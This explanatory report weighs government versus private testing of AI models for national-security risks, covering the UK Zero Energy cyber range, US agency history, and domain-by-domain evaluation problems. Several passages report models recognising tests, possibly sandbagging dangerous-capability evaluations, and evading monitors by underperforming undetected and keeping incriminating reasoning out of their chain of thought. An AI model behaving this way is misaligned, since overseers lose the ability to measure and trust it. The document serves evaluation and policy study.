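# Government or private-sector testing of AI for national-security risks: who is best placed to do it

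## What testing an AI model for national-security risk involves, and who does it

Advanced AI models can write software, plan laboratory work and operate a computer for hours without supervision. People could use the same abilities to break into networks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and governments, AI companies and private testing firms all try to measure how much a model would help someone do so. People disagree about who should do this testing. The strong claim is that only governments can assess these risks, because only they have classified knowledge of who the attackers are and what obstacles they face. A weaker claim is that governments should handle the steps that need their secrets or legal powers, and that most of the work should go to whoever does it best.

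*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before the US Congress at the start of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and run the tests. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations instead. The sponsors agree that government should be able to stop a release but disagree about who should run the tests, which are one step in a longer procedure.

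### An assessment, step by step

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, describes one of its cyber tests, for example, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest exercise of its kind that the institute had built.

Work of this sort begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route, and which steps they cannot yet manage. For a network like Zero Energy, the attacker might be a criminal group that has a foothold in a research company's systems and wants the research, but has nobody skilled enough to get from the foothold to the guarded servers. A model with those skills may turn this group's failed intrusion into a theft, whereas it would save time and money for a group that already employs such people.

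Somebody then has to build a test around the missing step. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks, that simulates a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), SpecterOps, a US security company, helped the institute build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence authority, helped review the security design. The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Its builders did not deliberately include an attack route. Building it took five months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time the institute used it.

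The tester also needs access to the model, usually in a different version from the one the public gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get a model past its refusals. A tester with only the public version would mostly learn how well the refusals hold up. UK AISI therefore ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. This lets a tester assess what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards or stolen it.

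Testers use a process called elicitation to get a model to show its full ability: they vary the prompts, supply tools, repeat the attempt or train the model further. In Zero Energy, the models started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with hacking tools, with access to the network but no login. They received only the objective. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429 for a typical success.

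Budgets of this size affect the results. The Last Ones, an earlier UK AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. Scores on it kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens, The Decoder reported. A tester with a much smaller budget would have published a lower score for the same model, with no good way of telling how much lower. Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts when UK AISI first tried it, and a later checkpoint (a version saved further on in the model's development) finished it in 6 of 10, AISI found.

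Elicitation can also fail because a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He worries that models may deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous knowledge, though he says this is more a general worry than a conclusion from the scores.

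This was a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. To succeed, a model had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the administrator account that controls the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The all-or-nothing score doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close. The Last Ones is more informative because the institute also counts the steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in its first test, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

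A score is also only as reliable as the test's set-up. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside Zero Energy and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. The unbroken string of successes is therefore good evidence about an attacker already inside a network, but much weaker evidence about one starting from the open internet. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

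Working out what such a result means for anyone's safety requires a risk assessment, which is a judgement of how likely and how harmful misuse is. That judgement depends on facts about attackers and targets that no test of the model can supply. The result may overstate the threat to real companies, because Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders. UK AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly on the simulated machines, and the network, unlike those of most companies, had no cloud services or real users. The result may also understate what the model can do. UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget, better tools or a human steering the model might each have improved them.

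There is no formula for weighing these against each other. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, judged the result a significant step up that changes the risk for every organisation. He also cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. UK AISI's researchers add that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, and would have to avoid or outpace its defenders.

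The judgement often depends on uplift, meaning how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other available help. Suppose 10 in 100 novices could complete some stage of an attack with a search engine and ordinary tools, and 35 in 100 could if they also had the model. The uplift would be 25 percentage points. A model that answered every question correctly, but only with information people could easily find elsewhere, would have an uplift near zero. Measuring uplift requires human participants and a comparison group, and UK AISI did not attempt it for Zero Energy. The comparison changes somewhat when a model does the whole job unaided, because the person's own skill then hardly matters, and anyone who can start the model and get it past its safeguards can use most of its capabilities.

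Finally, somebody has to publish the result or act on it. UK AISI published a summary and a technical report, and the NCSC urged British organisations to revisit their own risk assessments. Officials and companies can also hold a model back, while an outside tester who found the same danger could do little more than warn people. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

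### Developers, independent testers and governments

Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI used its own scale to rate the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High", one level lower, for biology and chemistry. The company gets the model to show what it can do, scores the results, judges them against thresholds it wrote, and decides whether to release the model.

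Independent testers are private or non-profit bodies outside both the developer and the government. Irregular, a security company, concentrates on cyberattacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, carry out an attack from planning to completion, and solve shorter tasks such as evading detection. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, works more on testing whether safeguards hold. It draws on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points.

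On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including tests of chemical and biological misuse. It developed 12 of them with the chipmaker Nvidia. The firm pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control over them. It also evaluates models privately for AI companies, so it is independent in the sense that it is separate from the developers, but some of its income comes from them. Outside firms also work with governments. SpecterOps, for example, helped to build the British government's hardest test.

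Several US government agencies share the work. Companies deal mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. Its current mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

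Classified work on cyber abilities involves the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) are responsible for nuclear weapons, which are missing from CAISI's list of examples. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS that brings the agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Homeland Security Department and the National Institutes of Health among the founding members. Members contribute specialists and equipment, and are meant to carry out risk assessments jointly. The American system is therefore already built on the assumption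 that no single agency, let alone a single company, knows enough to do every step.

Britain has concentrated more of the testing work in one body, UK AISI. It gets models before launch, builds its own cyber ranges, publishes its work, and consults the NCSC on cyber threats.

### From the first institutes to December 2026

Both countries founded their institutes in 2023. The American one was created as a result of an executive order by President Biden and was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Its mission was to lead US efforts on AI safety and trust. It made its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024.

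In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports his complaint that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new tasks were to be industry's main point of contact in the government, help write voluntary standards, examine foreign models for hidden backdoors, and represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. Testing for national-security risks remained part of its work and, once the language of safety and trust was gone, became one of the clearest reasons for the centre to exist.

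In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under revised terms, bringing the number of companies to five, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the NSA director the role described above and called for a voluntary scheme under which developers could show models to the government before release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted releases followed about three and a half weeks later.

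CAISI changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because of an order for US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Apart from the new term, its published list of tasks is almost word for word the list of June 2025. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

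Private testers gained a larger role in the meantime. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the administration (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies that had CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft was, but it is not one of the six.

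## Knowledge of threats: the case for government

The auditors that OpenAI, Google and the other signatories agreed to hire could put a model through a test like Zero Energy. Unless they hold security clearances, though, they cannot read what intelligence agencies have learned about the people who might misuse it. The main argument for government testing starts from this gap:

1. Judging how dangerous a model is takes facts about weapons, attackers and targets, as well as facts about the model.
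2. Governments keep many of those facts secret.
3. Private testers may not hold the secret facts.
4. Therefore private testers cannot complete the assessment.

Few people dispute that evaluators need facts from outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises them to ask what risk a model adds beyond that posed by the tools an attacker already has. It recommends that they name the harmful outcome and the attacker, identify the obstacle that the model removes, and estimate how removing it changes the attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill.

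The word "many" is a bigger problem, because the number of secrets in a domain doesn't determine how much they would change anyone's judgement of a model. Even a few may change it completely, so the argument has to be checked domain by domain. It also supports only the weaker claim that private testers cannot finish the job without the government's secrets. That doesn't mean the government can finish it without the companies' models and engineers.

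### Who makes the argument

When Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the British institute in October 2023, he said that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He argued that companies competing to build the best models quickest should not mark their own homework, and that only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. These reasons concern independence and authority more than secret knowledge, because a company that knew every relevant secret would still be judging its own models. Sunak also said that the government's efforts depended on collaboration with the companies, which had already given Britain privileged access to their models.

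The institute he founded, UK AISI, now describes its work in more cooperative terms. Its *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* calls "sustained two-way collaboration" between government and companies essential to understanding large-scale risks.

Several companies accept that they need the government's knowledge. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, published in May 2026, comes closest to Sunak's wording. It describes the technical, scientific and national-security expertise needed for this testing as "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. This is an exaggeration about technical skill, because private firms already do much of the testing, and Microsoft was announcing agreements with both institutes at the time. Microsoft concludes only that testing for these risks has to be a joint effort,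 to which it contributes its experience of building and running AI systems.

Anthropic makes a narrower point about nuclear weapons, that the sensitivity of the information makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone". Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, proposes a different division of work. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told a reporter that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, while Scale could easily build tests in any domain that officials care about. Scale would benefit commercially from this arrangement, but Fenkell's account states the weaker claim clearly.

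Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, uses this argument to support compulsory review. His bill would have the NSA carry out the reviews before release. On 17 November 2026 he said that outside testers are useful to developers but have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to take the government's place, MeriTalk reported. Outside testers could build capacity with money and time, but only the government can grant clearances. Gottheimer still left room for outside testers, so he was not arguing that government should do all the testing.

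Classified knowledge is a better reason than independence or rigour for giving government a special role in testing, because outsiders cannot acquire it by hiring better staff. Some officials defend government testing without mentioning secrets, as Chris Fall did when he was director of CAISI and it signed its May 2026 agreements. According to NIST, he said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" is essential to understanding advanced AI and its implications for national security. A well-run private laboratory could in principle supply both independence and rigour.

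### How secret facts change the result

A simple formula shows where this knowledge matters:

expected successful attacks added = number of groups × chance each tries × rise in success rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group interested in a certain kind of attack has a 10% chance of trying it in a given year, and that access to a model raises an attempt's chance of success by 2 percentage points. With 50 such groups, the model adds 50 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. With 2 groups, it adds 0.004, or one every 250 years. The danger differs by a factor of 25 even though the model and the test result are the same.

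The rise in the success rate is the uplift, which testers can measure at least roughly. Intelligence agencies know most about how many groups there are and how likely they are to try. A private tester who reports the 2-point rise has therefore found a real effect but cannot tell whether it matters.

Secret knowledge matters less when the test result is extreme. If the model gives attackers no help, there are no extra attacks, however many groups there are. If it raises the success rate by 50 points, even 2 groups produce 0.1 extra attacks a year, the same number as 50 groups did with the smaller rise. A private tester could clear the first model and warn about the second without ever seeing an intelligence report. Officials' knowledge of attackers is most likely to change the decision when the result is between these extremes.

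The formula is crude. It ignores how many people each attack would hurt, and it treats all groups alike, although a model may help novices a great deal and a state laboratory hardly at all. It also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. For example, if each of the 50 groups has a 10% chance of trying and a 5% chance of success without the model, there are 0.25 expected successes a year. If the model raises the chance of success to 7% and, by making the attack look feasible, also raises the chance of trying to 15%, the total becomes 0.525. The increase is 0.275, nearly three times what the simple formula gave. Testing the model alone could not reveal that change in people's intentions.

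To measure the rise in the success rate, a tester has to know which steps an attack requires and what a correct answer looks like. In some domains those facts are secret, which further strengthens the case for government.

### Nuclear weapons

The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets up a category of secret called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material such as plutonium, except for whatever the government has declassified. The category covers information no matter who produced it, and lawyers often call such information "born secret". A private tester who worked out a missing design step to mark a model's answer might therefore create Restricted Data. American courts have never settled how far the government can enforce the law against people who work out such information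 for themselves.

However, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) observes that physicists could readily have worked out much of the nuclear information that the government later declassified. The 1954 Act was also meant to promote civilian nuclear energy, and it says that the spread of scientific information about atomic energy should be encouraged. Any tester can therefore draw on a good deal of nuclear physics, but not on the engineering of a working weapon.

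OpenAI ran into this limit when it tested o1, an earlier model. It used no classified information or Restricted Data, and said in the model's system card that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. From what it could test, OpenAI concluded that the version of o1 with safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but it added that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Energy Department. OpenAI thus conceded that it could not fully measure even its own model's contribution, the part of the formula that private testers usually handle best.

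Anthropic and the NNSA shared some of the work of testing, with Anthropic supplying the model and the NNSA supplying people who could recognise a dangerous answer. In April 2024 the agency's staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The model ran in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

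After a year of this, the two organisations began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. The NNSA listed warning signs that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build the classifier.

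The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated several hundred more (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

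Anthropic announced the results in August 2025, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which would leave about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. Zero false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is encouraging but not conclusive. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have almost a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of 80. In real use, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, that error rate would produce far more false alarms than genuine cases.

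The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic published no comparable accuracy figures for real traffic, so the evidence that the classifier works outside the laboratory is mostly the company's assurances and a few examples.

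The classifier is also a safeguard rather than an assessment of how dangerous Claude is. Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's scores but not what the NNSA's staff learned about the model in a year of red-teaming. It therefore shows that officials' knowledge can be used inside a company without revealing the underlying secrets, but it provides very little information about the size of the nuclear risk.

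Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to catch. But models also combine and extend what they have read, and physicists worked out many nuclear secrets from published science. Testing whether a given model can do the same requires someone who knows the secrets to check its answers. Khlaaf's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the value of the classifier, but not the need for government testers.

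### Biology

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and much of the relevant expertise is in universities, companies and non-profit institutes. The US government acknowledged this in late 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute requested advice on methods for assessing chemical and biological AI models. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) replied with *NIST AISI RFI* (2024), to which its security working group contributed. In its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the government for guidance on which models could have capabilities dangerous enough to require safeguards. It also warned that any threshold based on computing power would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

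Outside researchers can also measure uplift without secret information. Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley compared novices who had access to AI models with novices who had only internet search. Participants did biology tasks on a computer, and some tasks took up to 13 hours. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the benchmarks, and the novices with models beat them on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

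Private testers are supposed to be able to measure this factor in the formula, and here they measured it well. But the study cannot show how many people want to make a biological weapon, or whether these tasks are what prevent them from doing so. Making a weapon also takes hands-on skills, which researchers have had to test separately with novices in a laboratory.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates statistically how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Many of the tasks were no longer informative, and models' recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which people theorise are also the ones relevant to real risks. That theory may well be right, but an agency that knew where actual weapons programmes had got stuck could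 check it against that knowledge.

*SciHazard* (2026) is more critical of the private and academic work, arguing that earlier tests of dangerous scientific knowledge mostly measured factual recall and had little connection to real misuse. Its own questions cover every stage of misusing a hazardous substance or technique, across 12 disciplines. It also argues that the AI systems often used to mark such tests lack the expertise to do so and judge answers by superficial features. The test-builders had asked questions that were easy to write and mark. Neither this nor the poor marking came from a lack of security clearances, and other researchers could see the problems and try to fix them using public knowledge.

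The government's contribution in biology is therefore mostly information about people: which groups have sought pathogens, what they obtained, and where they failed. This information may be decisive for a particular assessment. Officials can supply it without writing the biology questions or running the tests, though they may need to do so where questions draw on secret results from old weapons programmes.

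### Chemistry

Chemistry already has a working example of this division of labour. DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership between Scale AI and CAISSI, came out on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the two had announced their partnership in February 2025, under a type of agreement that lets government and companies do joint research. Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

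DualChem's questions concern dual-use chemistry, which can serve good or bad ends. According to Scale, earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem contains realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could yield something useful or dangerous.

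Scale ran the benchmark on roughly 30 models. On average, the models answered about 50% of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was. Sehwag was most surprised that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found that they did not.

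These results are more informative about the models' safeguards than about the danger the models pose. A score of 67% could be alarming if the questions cover a step that real groups are stuck on, or unimportant if those groups already have a textbook that explains it. Fenkell seems to accept this, since he leaves the analysis to the government. The public will probably never see that analysis, because the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

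DualChem also shows how small the government's contribution can be. Fenkell credits officials with knowledge across different kinds of risk and the ability to bring people together, but the only specific decision he attributes to them is the choice of chemistry. Scale's researchers could already build a national-security benchmark of their own. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test whether models' safeguards hold up against threats to national security and public safety without blocking harmless users. If officials had secret information about chemical attackers, they could best use it to decide which of DualChem's 600 questions matter most.

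Another reason for secrecy, according to Fenkell, is that models learn from widely distributed tests and then score better than they should. He therefore wants governments to have tests that no model has seen. This is a sensible precaution, but a private tester can take it too by keeping its questions off the internet.

*EAIRA* (2025) describes a more technical way of using government expertise, a chemical-risk benchmark called CHEMRISK. Its developers worked with experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. They tested whether models could predict a crystal's density and heat of formation, which chemists need to know to understand explosives and other energetic materials. Specialists who know what makes a material dangerous can choose harmless properties like these that track the danger, and testers without clearances can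 then run the tests. The weakness is that a model's skill at predicting density may not match its usefulness to a bomb-maker.

### Cyberattacks

Both sides have a good case in cybersecurity. Governments spy on foreign hackers and may know which groups are preparing an attack, what tools they have, and which unpublished software flaws they have collected. Those facts can change what a test result means. Presumably, one reason to have the NSA director decide which models count as covered frontier models is that the agency knows more about the attackers than anyone in industry does.

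Many people in the private sector know how to attack a computer. Security companies are hired to break into their clients' networks, and they also investigate real intrusions and publish reports on the groups responsible. The owners of a network usually know more about its defences than any intelligence agency does. Government is therefore not the only source of information about computer attackers, and it often has to ask companies for information about their targets.

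Private testers can also partly measure the obstacles an attacker faces. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at the security company depthfirst, sets three tasks for each of 430 software vulnerabilities, or 1,290 in total: analysing the flaw, writing code that demonstrates it, and writing code that exploits it. A "Task Weaponization Score" estimates how much a model's answer reduces the remaining effort needed to misuse the flaw. The models tested did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

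The score is close to what CSIS asks for, and producing it required no classified information. But how much effort remains depends on the attacker. An experienced criminal might finish in an afternoon what a student could not finish at all, and the score doesn't show how many of each are at work. Officials can help more here by telling testers which kinds of attacker to worry about than by building another set of exploitation tasks.

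### Replies to the argument

However, the ban on private testers holding secrets is a government decision, which the government can change. It already makes exceptions. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* mentions OpenAI researchers with security clearances who take part in the company's work on nuclear security. CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, and OpenAI has agreed with the Pentagon to deploy its systems on classified networks. Gottheimer says that outside testers lack clearances, but Congress and the agencies could reduce that problem by granting more of them.

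Security clearances for private testers could not entirely remove the government's advantage in knowledge of threats. Clearances generally go only to American citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. They also give access only to the information that a person's work requires. This restriction applies inside government too, which helps explain why NIST's TRAINS taskforce has so many member agencies. A cleared tester who finds a serious danger may be unable to explain it to colleagues, let alone to the public. And an auditor whose business depends on a clearance has a reason to avoid offending the agency that can withdraw it.

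Companies can also hire former officials who had access to secret information. Anthropic's advisory council includes former leaders from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department. Former officials know how threats develop and what questions to ask, and that knowledge may be more useful to people designing tests than any single document. But they must not pass on what they learned in confidence, and what they know about particular groups goes out of date.

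A more promising answer is for agencies to share their conclusions but keep their sources secret. The NNSA did this with its list of warning signs, and Livermore's experts did something similar when they helped choose properties that could stand in for dangerous ones. The same approach could work for the formula. An agency might tell a tester to assume between 5 and 20 capable groups, each with a 5% to 10% chance of trying, without saying how it knows. If the tester measured a rise of 2 percentage points, the model would add between 0.005 and 0.04 successful attacks a year. These figures are also invented, but a range like this would be enough for many decisions and would not reveal any informant or intercepted message.

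Companies could use such estimates, since some already try to judge risk as well as capability. Anthropic, for example, says it expects to publish a risk report every three to six months that goes beyond the capability tests in its system cards. These companies now have to fill gaps in their knowledge of attackers with public information and guesswork.

If the agency shares only its conclusions, the tester cannot check them. If the agency leaves an important warning sign off its list, a company could build a classifier that matches the list perfectly and still misses the danger. Analysts may disagree strongly about the range of 5 to 20 groups, or the range may rest on a single unreliable source.

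The most serious objection to relying on secret knowledge is that it can be wrong and stay wrong because so few people can challenge it. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion the following year. Agencies can also underestimate a threat, counting two small groups when there are fifty because the rest have never attracted attention. In the example above, that mistake would make a model look 25 times safer than it is, a larger error than most testers are likely to make in measuring what the model can do.

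Agencies can lower this risk by letting cleared specialists from outside government examine their estimates, and by comparing those estimates with what security companies and scientists see. If a government refuses to do either, everyone else has to trust estimates that nobody independent has checked, which is much the same complaint Sunak made about AI companies.

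## Access to the model: what testers need and who gets it

An agency must be able to run a model to assess it, however much it knows about attackers. Before release, the developer decides who may run a new model, in which version and for how long. Once an open-weight model is published, anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and test it in private. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House excluded such models from its voluntary testing programme. The dispute over access is therefore about closed models, which run only on computers that the developer controls or has approved.

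### What each kind of access reveals

Testers with black-box access send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's workings, and white-box access gives a full one (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

Black-box access to the public version is the least useful kind, because the model's refusals get in the way:

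share of tasks completed = share the model can do × share it does not refuse

Suppose model A can do 80% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses 90% of them, while model B can do only 10% and refuses 20%. Both complete 8%. The test has mostly measured safeguards, and it doesn't show that model A would be far more capable of helping someone who got past them. Excluding the refused tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a well-trained model refuses the most dangerous requests most often, so the tester would be left with the milder ones.

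Testers therefore ask for reduced-safeguard models, which come in two main forms. The developer can switch off the filters around a model or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. OpenAI says UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for a test in summer 2026 "to measure underlying capability". A model with its filters off may still refuse because of its training, so a tester needs to know which form it has received.

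Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This helps them tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, declined to help, or held back on purpose. But the reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being caught, though this is evidence of its capability rather than its usual behavior.

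Grey-box access helps testers assess rare answers. A model chooses each token with some probability, and a tester who can see those probabilities can work out how likely a whole answer is. If a dangerous answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, a black-box tester would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with the probabilities could calculate the chance of that exact wording from one pass through the model. Long answers are harder to assess this way because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. Grey-box testers can also train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that no prompt revealed.

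White-box testers can see the model's activations (the internal signals it produces as it works) and its gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would alter the output). They may be able to detect abilities that don't show in the model's answers or reasoning. Most of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

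Testers also need documents and time. A list of the dual-use topics in the training data helps them decide where to look, and the company's own test results show what it has already tried. With three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, since a tester who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer runs. Fuller documents can also help because they make results quicker to interpret, but they are less useful when testers have little time to read them.

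### The three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, versions saved during training, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Further training on the tester's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, further training towards a goal the tester defines, direct access to the filters |
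| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, the company's statements about its own tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations and settings, detailed description of the company's test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
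| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A step change in ability, where the release decision depends on the result |

The levels are an attempt to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. The code does say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The paper equates AL1 with the code's "best practice", AL2 with "the state of the art" and AL3 with "more innovative" methods, but acknowledges that others may read the code differently.

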